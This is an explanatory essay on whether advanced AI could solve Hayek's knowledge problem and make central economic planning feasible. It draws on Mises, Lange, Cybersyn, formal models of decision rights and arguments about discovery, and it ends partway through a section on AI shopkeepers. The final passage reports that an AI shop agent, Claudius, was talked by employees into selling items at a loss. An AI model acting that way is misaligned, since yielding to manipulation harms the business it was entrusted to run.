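# Could Advanced AI Solve Hayek's Knowledge Problem? The Debate over AI-Enabled Economic Planning

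## What is Hayek's knowledge problem, and why has AI reopened it?

The knowledge problem is an argument against central planning, in which one authority, rather than market exchange, determines what an economy produces, how and for whom. The argument is that no single mind or authority ever has access to all the knowledge needed to allocate resources well. The Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek gave the best-known version of this argument in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He was contributing to the socialist calculation debate, which was about whether a socialist economy could allocate resources rationally. Another Austrian economist, Ludwig von Mises, had started the debate in 1920. *The Socialist Calculation Debate* (Boettke, Candela and Truitt, 2024) covers a full century of it.

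*Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate* (Dapprich and Greenwood, 2024) recounts how, after the Soviet Union collapsed, people well beyond the free-market camp came to see a fully planned economy as unworkable. It argues that the question is still open because advances in computing matter more to it than the followers of Mises and Hayek accept. Since large language models appeared, economists, socialists, commentators and AI companies have joined the debate. They often conflate the claim that AI could plan an economy efficiently with the claim that it could give a few people control of one. These claims need separate evidence, because an AI that planned badly might still be an effective means of control.

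### Mises, Lange and prices without markets

Mises's argument in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920) concerns capital goods, the things firms use to make other things, such as coal, machine tools and half-finished steel. He thought people in a socialist society could still exchange consumer goods and use money to do so. He also assumed, as Dapprich and Greenwood point out, that the planners meant well and already had a list of the final goods society wanted. But the planners must still choose among the many ways of producing those goods. Because the community owns all capital goods, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no money prices. Without those prices, the planners cannot add up what a method of production costs.

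Mises gives the example of a new railway, which would make some goods cheaper to carry but use up labour, iron, coal and machines to build. In a market economy, the builder converts all of this into money and checks whether the savings exceed the cost. A planning office has only quantities in different units, such as tonnes of coal and hours of labour, and cannot subtract one from the other. It can still order the railway built, but only on the basis of vague estimates.

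Many socialists of the time proposed hours of labour as the common unit. Mises answered with an example. Good P takes 8 hours of work plus 2 units of a raw material, and good Q takes 9 hours plus 1 unit. Each unit of the material takes 1 hour to produce, so P takes 8 + 2 = 10 hours in total and Q takes 9 + 1 = 10 hours. Labour accounting therefore treats the two goods as equal, even though P uses twice as much of the material and, where the material is scarce, making P means giving up more than making Q.

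Mises allowed one exception, an economy in which nothing ever changed. Planners there could take over the market's last arrangement and repeat it indefinitely, but he thought such an economy could exist only in theory.

The socialist reply drew on mathematics older than Mises's article. In 1908 the Italian economist Enrico Barone had shown that planners could, in principle, write the conditions for an efficient plan as simultaneous equations and solve them for prices. As the Polish economist Oskar Lange later described the exchange, Hayek and the British economist Lionel Robbins objected that nobody could in practice solve thousands of equations at once. Lange's own contribution of 1936–37 was a way around that objection.

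Lange's scheme, which the economist Abba Lerner also helped to develop, is called market socialism. As Econlib's *Oskar Ryszard Lange* summarises it, the government owns the major industries and a central planning board sets prices, while households still choose consumer goods and jobs in markets. Managers of state firms treat the board's prices as given and expand output until the cost of one more unit equals the price. The board can start with any prices. It raises a good's price when demand exceeds supply, lowers it when supply exceeds demand, and stops when the two are equal. It can therefore find prices that balance supply and demand by responding to shortages and surpluses instead of solving the equations. In a foreword to the Mises Institute's *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, the economist Jacek Kochanowicz quotes Lange's suggestion that a statue of Mises should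 stand in the great hall of the Central Planning Board, to thank him for forcing socialists to face the question.

### Hayek's reply and the price of tin

Hayek opened his 1945 essay by conceding that if someone had all the relevant information and knew everyone's preferences and all the available means, finding the best use of resources would be a matter of pure logic. He objected that nobody is ever in that position, because the relevant facts exist only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" held by separate people. Anyone who starts with Barone's equations assumes that somebody has already collected the numbers that go into them, along with a list of the efficient ways to make each product.

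Hayek allowed that experts may well be the best custodians of scientific knowledge, but he was concerned with a more ordinary kind, knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". One person knows of a machine that stands idle half the week, another of a surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supply. A shipper makes a living by filling the empty holds of tramp steamers. Official statistics leave out such facts because statisticians have to lump together items that differ in location and quality, and those differences may be crucial to a particular decision. The facts also go out of date. Goods keep flowing because people make new arrangements every day, with one supplier stepping in at once when another fails to deliver.

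The planner lacks local knowledge, which seems to imply that decisions should be left to the "man on the spot". He knows his own surroundings but very little about the rest of the economy. Hayek used the market for tin to show how prices make up for this.

Suppose that someone finds a new use for tin, or that one of the sources of tin disappears. The few people who know of this directly bid for tin that others have been using, or have less of it to sell, and the price rises. A manufacturer on another continent has heard nothing about it and sees only that tin costs more. But she knows which of her products could use a thinner coating and which could use a different metal, so she cuts back on tin where doing so costs her least. Her extra orders for the other metal raise its price, so its existing users cut back too, and the adjustment spreads to substitutes for the substitutes and to the goods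 that firms make from all of them. Tin moves to the more urgent use, though hardly anyone who adjusted has learned what that use was.

Her decision combines two kinds of knowledge. The price tells her how scarce tin has become compared with other things. She already knows how her own plant can best adapt, which no price conveys. A central planner who wanted the same result would have to gather that second kind of knowledge from every user of tin or leave the decision to them. Hayek did not think that markets coordinated these decisions perfectly, and he noted that prices work less well as they become more rigid. He granted that one mind with all the information might conceivably reach the same solution, but he denied that any mind could have all of it.

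### Four obstacles to a central plan

The knowledge problem consists of at least four separate problems, though both sides often treat it as one. A technology that solves one of them may not solve the others.

The most familiar difficulty is computation. Even if every relevant fact were already in a database in usable form, someone would still have to work out the best plan. That is a very large mathematical problem, and faster computers directly help to solve it.

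The information must first reach the planner. A warehouse keeper could report a surplus in one sentence, but a planner needs millions of such reports, in enough detail and before they go out of date. Networks and cheap storage help with this, but a faster processor alone does not, because it can only work on data that has already arrived.

Tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully put into words, is harder to send. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* gives the example of a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a business owner asks for more time on a loan. She is responding to his posture, the rhythm of his speech and her memory of earlier meetings, but she could not list these cues on a form. Dapprich and Greenwood count Hayek's shipper as another case of tacit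 knowledge. That may read a little too much into the 1945 essay, which mostly gives examples of facts that a person could state if asked, and emphasizes how local and short-lived those facts are.

The last obstacle is that some knowledge does not exist until people compete and trade. The economist Timothy Taylor writes on his blog, Conversable Economist, that firms do not know what their costs will be, or how they will cope with a shock, until they are in the middle of it. Consumers find out what they will choose when they face actual goods at actual prices. Nobody can transmit this knowledge or compute with it beforehand, because nobody has it yet. Hayek made this his main theme in a 1968 lecture that described competition as a discovery process.

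Faster computing alone therefore addresses little beyond the problem of computation. Dapprich and Greenwood would not separate computation so sharply from the search for better production methods. They observe that, in the Austrian account, people conduct this search by calculating with prices, so a new calculation technique might improve the search too.

A planner who overcame all four obstacles could still face a problem of incentives. A factory manager may know exactly how much the plant can produce and still report less, hoping for an easier target. Hayek made this argument against Lange in 1940. According to Kochanowicz in the Mises Institute edition, Hayek asked what would motivate the heads of state enterprises and what would keep them from cheating, and he predicted that a great many controllers would be checking their calculations.

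### Computers enter the argument

Lange returned to the debate in a short essay, *The Computer and the Market*, published in 1967, two years after his death. He wrote that if he were rewriting his work of the 1930s, his answer to Hayek and Robbins would be "so what's the trouble?" He argued that a computer could now solve the whole system of equations "in less than a second", and that the market, with its slow trial and error, could be seen as "a computing device of the preelectronic age".

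This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody could solve the equations, but the essay does not address Hayek's later question of where the numbers in the equations would come from. Lange was more cautious than his most famous lines suggest. He liked the computer because it could make its trial runs without putting a real economy through booms and slumps. But he expected some economic processes to be too complex for any machine, and he thought the actual market would have to confirm a computer's forecasts of what consumers would buy.

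Lange also noticed that investment creates wants. A television industry creates the demand for television sets, "not the other way round". He saw this as an argument against markets, because today's prices are a poor guide to investments that will change tomorrow's conditions, so he wanted planners to make the long-term decisions. But this is also a problem for planners, who must estimate the demand for a product that no one has yet seen.

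In 1961, according to Gerovitch in *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*, a group of Soviet scientists proposed a countrywide network of computer centres that would process economic information and suggest improvements to the national economy. The computer scientist Viktor Glushkov took up the idea, and on 1 October 1970 he asked the Politburo to fund his All-State Automated System. *The Soviet InterNyet*, an essay from the Center for International Relations and Sustainable Development, says the economy would still have run on state plans, with computer models predicting equilibria before they happened. The Politburo did not fund it. Cosmos Institute attributes the refusal to the system's cost, more than a trillion dollars in today's money. The historian Benjamin Peters (2016), in *The Soviet Internet*, stresses infighting among institutions and rules out technical backwardness, since the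 Soviet military had working networks. Because nobody ever ran the system, its fate is weak evidence about whether computers could have planned the Soviet economy.

Chile got further. In July 1971 Fernando Flores, an engineer in Salvador Allende's socialist government, wrote to the British management theorist Stafford Beer for help in running a fast-growing state sector. The result was Project Cybersyn, whose history Eden Medina tells in *Project Cybersyn*. Beer's team had access to a single mainframe computer. They planned to link it to the factories with telex machines, since the previous government had bought 400 of them and left them in storage. Forecasting software would check production figures for signs of trouble, and an economic simulator would let officials try out policies.

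Medina (2011) notes in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* that Chile never completely implemented the system, and the military coup of September 1973 ended it. The telex network was useful in October 1972, when a strike by truck owners threatened supplies across the country. Beer estimated that it carried 2,000 messages a day, which the government used to find out which roads were open and to send fuel and raw materials where people needed them most. The network transmitted information successfully, but people still made the decisions. Beer himself seems to have seen that the centre's knowledge was limited. He wanted workers to design the models of their own factories because he thought nobody was better qualified than a man who had spent his life in the plant.

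The idea returned with the growth of online data. In 2016 Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese company Alibaba, predicted that data and AI would make it possible to plan and predict market forces and "finally achieve a planned economy". Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela replied in a 2023 paper that Ma was repeating Lange's error of treating a problem of knowledge as one of computation.

That reply is harder to make against systems that can read text, images and sensor data. Before Cybersyn's software could monitor a factory, Medina explains, researchers had to study the enterprise and decide which indicators mattered, and the computer received nothing else. A language model can process a repair log or a supplier's email as written. Cameras and sensors can record what a skilled worker does without the worker having to explain it. Hayek's complaint about statistics also applies only partly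 to such records, because nobody has to lump unlike things together before sending them to the centre. These systems are therefore relevant to the problems of transmission and tacit knowledge, which faster computing did not address. On this basis, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue, in Cosmos Institute's summary, that AI could erode the traditional advantages of decentralisation.

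## Could AI gather and process the knowledge spread across an economy?

Martin Sandbu, who comments on European economics for the Financial Times, argued in August 2026 that AI could gather and process the knowledge spread across an economy. He thought that if AI fulfils even a portion of its promise, it might make possible the planned economy, which was "never remotely realistic — until now". Most people expect AI to intensify capitalism instead. INDEP, a network that studies democratic economic planning, includes an extract from Sandbu's article in its post *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026).

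His central claim is that AI could predict who wants what, and who can produce it at what cost, "better than market prices could ever summarise". The economist Craig Pirrong quotes and rejects this claim in Streetwise Professor's *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*.

The claim has some force. Hayek's manufacturer learns from the price only that tin has become scarcer. A week-long flood at a mine or lasting demand from a new industry could raise the price by the same amount, but she might want to respond differently to each. If a planner could use AI to read every mine's reports and every buyer's orders, the planner could respond to the cause of a shortage as well as its size.

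Sandbu's evidence includes the algorithms that already predict individual behaviour, which suggest that records of past purchases contain a lot of information about people's tastes. But these algorithms mostly predict choices among goods already on sale at known prices, while a planner would need to know how much of one thing people would give up for another.

### A headquarters and its managers

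In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) assume transformative AI, meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work humans can. They ask how it would change the best allocation of decision rights, the authority to decide how to use an asset.

One of their examples is a café chain with a headquarters and two local managers, in which either headquarters or the managers can own the cafés. Each party first makes an effort that no contract can specify, as when a manager learns what her neighbourhood likes to eat. Later they divide the surplus according to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that gives each party the average of what it adds when it joins the group, taken over every possible order of joining. A manager who owns her café adds something even if she joins before headquarters, because she can run it alone, while a manager who owns nothing adds nothing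 until headquarters has joined. Ownership therefore gives her a stronger reason to make the effort.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig represent Hayek's argument by assuming that local knowledge is inalienable, so nobody can separate it from the manager who has it, and that a café is worthless without it. If headquarters owns both cafés but works with only one manager, the second café is useless to headquarters and that manager because the person who understands it is absent. Headquarters therefore has the same incentive to invest whether or not it owns the cafés, while the managers have a stronger incentive if they own them. As a result, local ownership produces the larger surplus (the chapter's Proposition 2).

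If AI makes the knowledge alienable, headquarters can own each café together with the knowledge needed to run it. The best arrangement depends on two numbers. The coordination multiplier λ, which is at least 1, is the factor by which a manager's effort yields more when headquarters directs the cafés jointly. The local autonomy parameter α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the return on her effort that a manager could still get without headquarters.

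Let v be the return on a little extra effort when one manager and headquarters work with her café alone. She arrives last in a third of the possible orders, and what she adds then does not depend on who owns the cafés. In a sixth of the orders she finds only headquarters there, and in the other half she arrives before headquarters. The orders in which she is not last give her an incentive of λv/6 under central ownership and v/6 + αv/2 under local ownership. Central ownership therefore gives her the stronger incentive only if λ is greater than 1 + 3α.

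Headquarters itself always has a stronger incentive to invest under central ownership. Central ownership is therefore sure to produce the larger surplus when

λ > 1 + 3α.

This is Proposition 1. If α is 0.2, for instance, joint direction must raise the return on a manager's effort by more than 60%.

### How processing capacity changes the result

Headquarters might have all the knowledge and still be unable to use it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore extend the model to N managers and let headquarters process only K of their assets. If the managers are all alike, Proposition 3 says that central ownership is better when

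λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With ten cafés and an α of 0.2, the expression in brackets is 1 + 0.2 × 11/9, or about 1.24. If headquarters can process only two cafés, central ownership needs a λ above about 6.2, because the gains from coordinating two have to make up for the weaker incentives of all ten managers. Better processing alone lowers that threshold to about 2.5 at K = 5 and about 1.2 at K = 10.

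These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Central ownership does better whenever λ is above the threshold, but it may also do better when λ is below it, for example because headquarters' own investment is especially valuable. The thresholds therefore do not mark the point at which an economy should switch from one system to the other.

Proposition 3 also compares only two extremes. A headquarters able to process the knowledge of two cafés could buy those two and leave the other eight to their managers. The model applies the same λ to every combination of assets, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call a "quite strong" assumption. They also do not measure λ or α in any real firm. The model is a convincing argument that AI pushes towards central control, but it can't be used to estimate how far.

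### Can AI make tacit knowledge transferable?

The model's result depends on whether AI can separate knowledge from the people who have it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think it does, partly by making existing records easier to use and partly by finding patterns no human could, as in fraud detection. Their boldest claim is that AI also extracts tacit know-how from recordings of people at work. They cite self-driving fleets, which learn from the data their vehicles collect.

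People's inability to explain what they know does not prove that a machine cannot acquire it. Driving was once a standard example of a skill that nobody could reduce to instructions, and Polanyi held that no amount of theory about cars could replace a driver's skill. Machines have since learned to drive, as Cosmos Institute concedes, and they did so without anyone writing the skill down.

Cosmos Institute argues that driving is mostly seeing and moving, whereas a bank manager who senses trouble in a borrower's manner is interpreting another person's intentions. She also takes part in the conversation she is judging, and her reputation suffers if she is wrong. Someone also has to decide what to record, and a transcript may omit the handshake or pause that mattered. One answer is that a model need not share her experience if it reaches the same decisions, and that a system that talked to borrowers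 itself could learn which questions to ask.

Lending offers a way to test this. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. The company's AI model examines more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much and on what terms. A loan officer then meets the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision. For loans approved in 2024, the paper compared the profit from the officers' decisions with the profit from following the AI's recommendations. On average, the officers reduced profit by about 0.5% of the amount lent, though they improved on the AI in 52% of cases.

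Officers added more when they used soft information, which is hard to quantify, such as whether the borrower's family would help or an existing client had recommended him. They added less when they were tired or had personal connections to the borrower. These results suggest that a good model captures most of what matters in an ordinary loan decision. But the sample leaves out applications that the officers rejected, where a feeling that something was wrong would have been most useful. The researchers also measured soft information through the officers' written comments, which included only what the officers could put into words.

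More recent evidence is similarly mixed. *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a general-purpose GPT model predicted whether borrowers on the LendingClub platform would repay about as well as machine-learning models built for the task. The GPT model used written loan and credit data, so the result is little evidence of whether AI can read a borrower's face. Loan officers still had something to contribute in a field experiment that the researcher Tian Lu describes in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). They made more accurate decisions when encouraged to question the AI's recommendations instead of just accepting them.

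People can pass some of their knowledge to a model through what they write. Wu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction*, had ChatGPT refine loan officers' written assessments and found that the refined text helped predict defaults. But the loan officers had already met the borrowers and formed opinions of them.

AI can also worsen the information lenders receive. In *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age*, Cong, Guo and colleagues (2024) used ChatGPT to rewrite old loan applications from Prosper, an American lending platform. The new versions were better written but more alike, and they revealed less about who would repay. In the researchers' simulations, returns fell from 23.9% to 14.5% when lenders did not adapt, but recovered to 20.6% when they relied more on hard data. A planner could face the same problem if factories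 and households used AI to write their requests for resources.

Learning local knowledge is also different from moving it to the centre. Upadhyaya argues in *Agents Cross the Hayekian Frontier* that AI agents can acquire such knowledge by working in one place for a long time. An agent in a law firm might learn which precedents the partners prefer and how much risk a client will accept. The essay gives examples but no test of how much such agents learn. Even if Upadhyaya is right, the agent's knowledge could stay in the firm. It would be much easier to copy to a central planner than a lawyer's experience would be, but the firm would have to allow the copying or be forced to.

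Some AI developers doubt that such collection would work. The company Thinking Machines cited Hayek and wrote that gathering knowledge for a centralised intelligence "faces the same challenge" as central planning. The Wall Street Journal quoted the passage in July 2026, and Cafe Hayek (2026) reproduces it.

### The limits that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledged that AI may handle common situations well but fail in rare ones, for which it has little data. They gave the example of radiologists, who may recognise unusual cases that a model has hardly seen. They also thought people were better at reading subtle expressions and at physical tasks such as folding laundry.

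These were judgements about the systems of 2025, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expected the human advantage to shrink. *AI and the upside-down world* (2026), a column from the Dutch pension investor APG, notes that by September 2026 AI was solving mathematical problems that researchers had failed to solve for decades. Those successes make it harder to argue that AI can only repeat familiar patterns. They are weaker evidence about how AI would handle unusual customers or machines, because a mathematician can check a proof, while a planner may not find out for months that a decision was wrong. In any case, a weakness of current AI does not show that planning is impossible in principle.

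However capable AI became, some delay would remain because signals take time to travel. A nearby machine can therefore react sooner than a distant one. This matters for high-speed trading and for a rover on Mars, but very little for deciding where to send surplus steel.

Incomplete contracts are a more serious limit. Even very capable machines could not list in advance everything that might happen, and their own actions would add further possibilities. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that separate AI agents might therefore need authority to act when something unforeseen happens. They also expect some control to stay local because of laws and because people want humans to make certain decisions. They conclude that transformative AI would make decision-making much more centralised, but not that one authority would make every decision.

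### Do Walmart and Mrs. Fields show that planning scales?

Large companies already plan a great deal. In the 1980s, headquarters at Mrs. Fields Cookies used a system to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples, what to bake, and whether to call in extra staff. The company's co-founder, Debbi Fields, said a manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan".

Walmart did something similar on a much larger scale. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig write that from 1987 the company linked its stores by satellite to its headquarters in Bentonville, where managers could see sales of individual products in real time. By 1991 its Retail Link system was automatically generating replenishment orders for each store. Central managers decided what each store would stock and how much. Cosmos Institute notes that some Marxist economists regard Walmart and Amazon as planned economies made possible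 by technology.

These cases show that a headquarters can profitably take over decisions that seemed to require someone on the spot, even with technology far weaker than today's AI. But both companies plan inside a market. Mrs. Fields can look up the price of butter, and Walmart can compare the cost of a new warehouse with the cost of hiring more trucks, because other people also bid for land, vehicles and labour. If Walmart stocks the wrong goods, its customers can go elsewhere and its accounts show a loss. A planner for the whole economy would have no outside market to supply those prices. Mises's railway builder faces this difficulty, which neither company has had to solve.

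In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a discussion of the chapter, the economist Avi Goldfarb doubts that the model supports "sweeping conclusions about Hayek, command economies, and socialism". He says this in a footnote and leaves the judgment to others, since political economy is not his main field.

Two features of the model are good reasons to share his doubt. First, its parties always end up working together, with everyone's knowledge available. Central ownership can weaken a manager's motive to learn about her neighbourhood, but headquarters never bakes the wrong thing because it lacks her knowledge, which is precisely the kind of mistake that worried Hayek. Second, the model takes the value of output as given, whereas an economy-wide planner would have to work out what each product was worth compared with everything else the same resources could make.

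### What if the planner could talk to everyone?

A planner for a whole economy would have to collect information from millions of people, and the method matters a great deal. *Economic Efficiency Requires Interaction* (Dobzinski, Nisan and Oren, 2013) compares having each person send the planner one report with having people respond to one another over several rounds.

In the simplest setting, there are n people and n goods. Each person wants one good and would accept any on a private list. A planner tries to give as many people as possible something on their lists. If each person can send only one short message, the planner can do very badly. Someone who would accept any of a thousand goods does not know which to mention, because the useful answer depends on what everyone else wants.

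An auction avoids this problem. All prices start at zero. In each round, everyone who still lacks a good asks for one of the goods that suit them best at current prices. The auctioneer gives each requested good to someone who asked for it and raises its price slightly. As popular goods become more expensive, people turn to others on their lists. The number of rounds needed to come close to the best result grows only with the logarithm of n, and each message only has to name a good. One-shot reports need exponentially more communication to do as well.

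Even a few rounds help. Dobzinski and colleagues give a method for n people and n goods whose result after k rounds is within a factor of roughly n^(1/(k+1)) of the best possible. With a million people and a million goods, and ignoring constants, that factor is about 1,000 after one round, 100 after two and 10 after five.

Better technology makes this example matter less in practice. Yes-or-no answers about a million goods take up only 125 kilobytes, which is easy to send, though tedious for a person to fill in. The result matters more when people want several goods and the value of each depends on what else they have. A second van, for example, is worth less to a builder who already owns one. There are more possible combinations of 300 goods than atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could report a value for each. Dobzinski and colleagues prove that an allocation based on a single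 round of reports can fall far short of the best one, even if the reports are very long and no combination is worth more than the sum of its parts. Under that restriction, repeated exchange can guarantee at least half of the best total value with a manageable amount of communication. If goods may also be worth more together, as bricks are with mortar, even repeated exchange can need an exponential amount of communication to come close to the best result.

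Good predictions could help a planner who receives only one round of reports, as Sandbu's argument would suggest. Dobzinski and colleagues cite an earlier result, again for goods that are never worth more together than separately. If everyone knows the probabilities of other people's valuations, and those valuations are independent, one round of bids achieves on average at least half of the best total value. The guarantee can fail when valuations are related, as they often are in a real economy. For example, a cold winter makes almost everyone want more fuel at once.

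The theorem's limits apply only to a single round of reports, so they don't apply to a planner that converses with everyone. Dobzinski and colleagues say that interactive planning, such as Lange and Lerner's market socialism, can essentially simulate a market. An AI system could ask millions of people what they need, tell them which goods had become scarce and ask again. In terms of communication, it could do whatever a market does. It might even do better, since it could ask why someone wanted more tin.

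Electricity grid operators already use a limited version of this method. Pirrong describes how American operators collect offers and bids for particular places and times, sometimes in intervals as short as five minutes, and use an algorithm to decide which power stations should run. They update their instructions as conditions change. But the bids come from companies that have their own money at stake and can buy fuel and equipment at market prices.

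A conversational planner for the whole economy would have to get equally good answers without those markets. Dobzinski and colleagues leave open how well processes with only a few rounds would work if people answered strategically, and a factory manager who wants more steel has a reason to exaggerate the need for it. Their model also assumes that people already know what each good, or combination of goods, is worth to them, and if they don't yet know, more rounds of questions cannot extract the answer.

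## Can a planner have the knowledge that competition creates?

Before Sony launched the Walkman in 1979, its surveys consistently found no demand for a tape player that could not record. Akio Morita, Sony's co-founder, had noticed that people took large stereos to the beach and played music in their cars, and he went ahead despite objections from the rest of the company. Cosmos Institute argues that no amount of data on what consumers said they wanted would have produced the Walkman, because the product itself partly created the desire for it.

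Morita based his hunch on behaviour that anyone could see, so an AI with enough sales records and video might have had the same idea. But the records could not have shown whether people would pay for a Walkman, and to find that out somebody had to make some and try to sell them. The story is also poor evidence that entrepreneurs predict demand better than surveys do. The Walkman is famous because it succeeded, and other companies have presumably ignored their surveys and lost money.

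### The argument from discovery

The general argument comes from Hayek's *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, a 1968 lecture cited here in a 2002 English translation. Hayek pointed out that nobody would hold a sports event or an examination if they knew the winner in advance, and he thought economic competition was likewise useful because its results can't be known beforehand. Economists usually start from a given list of scarce goods, but people have to discover through competition which things are goods and how scarce they are. People's skills are also partly hidden from a planner, because much of what a person knows is an ability to spot opportunities, which she can use only after she has learned from the market what others want and how urgently.

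Boettke and Candela (2023), in *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, apply this argument to AI. Their version has roughly these steps:

1. To allocate resources well, a planner must know what each method of production costs, what people want and which new products will work.
2. Some of these facts do not exist until people try out methods and products.
3. Trials show what is worth producing only if the people who run them own the resources at stake, trade them at market prices and make profits or losses.
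4. Central planning abolishes private ownership of capital goods and the trade in them.
5. A central planner will therefore lack some of the necessary knowledge, however much data and computing power it has.

Boettke and Candela insist on ownership because far more projects are technically possible than are worth the resources they use. They argue, in a passage quoted in Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation*, that without profits and losses nobody has an economically meaningful way to tell which projects are worthwhile. Boettke and Giguère's *Markets and Machines* adds that this process produces prices, so an algorithm cannot simply collect them as facts about the world. A higher price for lithium indicates that it is scarcer and also rewards anyone who finds a substitute.

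This argument applies even if AI is good at forecasting. But entrepreneurs also lack the knowledge before they run their trials, and many of those trials fail. Hayek accepted that discovery had considerable costs, and that a market produces less than would be possible if all the knowledge anyone had or could acquire were available at one point and "could be entered into a computer". He thought this an unfair standard because no known method could meet it. The fair comparison is between competing firms and whatever trial and error a planned economy could organise.

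On his blog, Streetwise Professor, Craig Pirrong adds a practical objection to Sandbu's suggestion that AI could learn about tastes and technology by collecting the prices of vast numbers of transactions. He argues that if AI allocates resources, those transactions will never occur. A planner could start with the market's last prices, but they would soon be out of date as machines broke down and workers found better ways to use them. Similarly, a trading algorithm can infer some of what investors know from share prices, but only while investors are trading.

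This objection is strongest for capital goods, which a planner would no longer let anyone trade. A planned economy would still produce plenty of other data, such as how much fuel a factory burned and how often its machines failed. It could also produce evidence of what consumers prefer if it let them choose between goods at different prices, as most socialist proposals do.

### What could replace market prices?

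Dapprich and Greenwood describe such a proposal, in which consumers would spend tokens that, unlike money, would not circulate. Shops would adjust token prices by trial and error, as in Lange's scheme. Planners would then compare each price with the cost of production. If apples sold for more than they cost relative to other goods, the next plan would include more apples, and if they sold for less, it would include fewer.

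Planners would need a measure of cost that did not come from a market. Dapprich uses shadow prices. The shadow price of a resource is how much the best possible result would improve if slightly more of that resource were available. Shadow prices come from linear programming, which the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich helped develop as a method of finding the best plan within fixed limits.

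Suppose planners have 100 tonnes of steel and 100 days of labour, and want to make as many pumps as possible. One method takes 2 tonnes and 1 day per pump, and another takes 1 tonne and 3 days. The best plan makes 40 pumps by the first method and 20 by the second, which uses up all the steel and labour. With one more tonne of steel the planners could make 0.4 more pumps, and with one more day of labour 0.2 more. These are the shadow prices of steel and labour, and they value both in the same unit, pumps. An engineer who invents a method that takes 1 tonne and 2 days per pump can use them to calculate that the inputs for each pump are worth 0.4 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.8 pumps. Since that is less than the one pump they produce, the method is worth adopting.

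Dapprich and Greenwood conclude that a computer can do the sorting that Boettke and Candela demand, starting with every technically possible method and picking out the ones worth using. This is a good answer to the claim that only market prices can rank known methods. The engineer also gets some of the guidance that Hayek's tin manufacturer got from a price, which she can combine with what she knows about her own plant.

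The computation might also be fast enough. The computer scientist Paul Cockshott projected that a supercomputer could calculate a five-year plan for 200 million products in 22 minutes, though he had tested his method only on small model economies. Planners could then recalculate every day as conditions changed. Dapprich's model calculates only totals for whole sectors, and Dapprich and Greenwood acknowledge that plans for individual firms would be much harder to compute.

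But the computer can rank only the methods someone has entered, using the quantities someone has reported. The engineer may believe that her method takes 2 days and find on the factory floor that it takes 4. Its cost is then 1.2 pumps, and the planners should drop it. The token shops have a similar limitation. They would have shown that people wanted the Walkman, but only after someone had decided to make it. Dapprich and Greenwood suggest using machine learning to forecast demand, which would help most with products that have a sales history.

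The economist Robert Murphy argues that planners would have to consider an infinite number of possible products, including holidays on Mars. Dapprich and Greenwood reply that no market does this either, since a limited number of entrepreneurs can each consider only a limited number of ideas. They also see no reason why engineers in a planned economy could not work on products that the planners had never thought of. That seems right, but somebody would have to decide which engineers got the materials and time they needed. Dapprich and Greenwood leave open how a planned economy would encourage innovation and motivate people to use the information in shadow prices. They suggest that it could reward successful innovators with extra consumer goods.

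### Does discovery need private owners?

Hayek's own comparisons suggest that competition may not require private ownership of capital. Scientists compete to make discoveries, and poets compete for prizes, without owning any. But Hayek saw an important difference between science and economic competition. Science looks for general regularities, which have plenty of time to prove their value, whereas economic competition mostly uncovers temporary circumstances. An idle machine may be busy again next week, so a committee that reviewed projects once a year would be of little use. Losses take resources away from a failing project sooner, and without anyone having to admit a mistake.

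Discovery seems to require that people can start trials without all having to persuade the same authority, and that the results change how many resources they control afterwards. If Morita had lost the argument at Sony, another company could still have made a portable player, whereas a single refusal would have stopped it if one board made every investment decision in the economy. A socialist government could avoid this by setting up many public investment funds, run by human managers or AI agents, and shrinking the budgets of those that chose badly.

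The funds would still need to know what their trials cost. If they bid against one another for steel and machines, the economy would again have a market in capital goods, though publicly owned ones. Boettke and Candela could fairly say that the planner had obtained the knowledge by giving up much of the planning. If the funds used shadow prices instead, the planner would keep control, but the costs would be only as accurate as the reports used to calculate them. The argument from discovery is therefore stronger against a single central plan than against public ownership.

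Cosmos Institute doubts that AI agents could replace entrepreneurs. It retells the economist Israel Kirzner's story of a mother who pays five dollars for a toy to calm her baby, then realises it is only a plastic container of marbles. She had marbles at home and could have made the toy for less than a dollar. She had all the facts but had not noticed the opportunity, and Cosmos Institute argues that such alertness is hard to program. It also argues that an AI has no personal stake in the outcome. It considers whether reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, could provide an equivalent, but argues that only a person who feels the competing risks can judge whether the rewards measure the right things.

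Competition can produce knowledge even if its participants don't feel their losses. When a shop goes bankrupt, other businesses can use its premises and learn from its failure, whether or not the owner was upset. The prospect of loss makes owners more careful beforehand, but whether an AI agent would be equally careful depends on its training, and experiments can test that.

### AI shopkeepers

In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had a version of Anthropic's Claude model, called Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase Claudius lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a loss.

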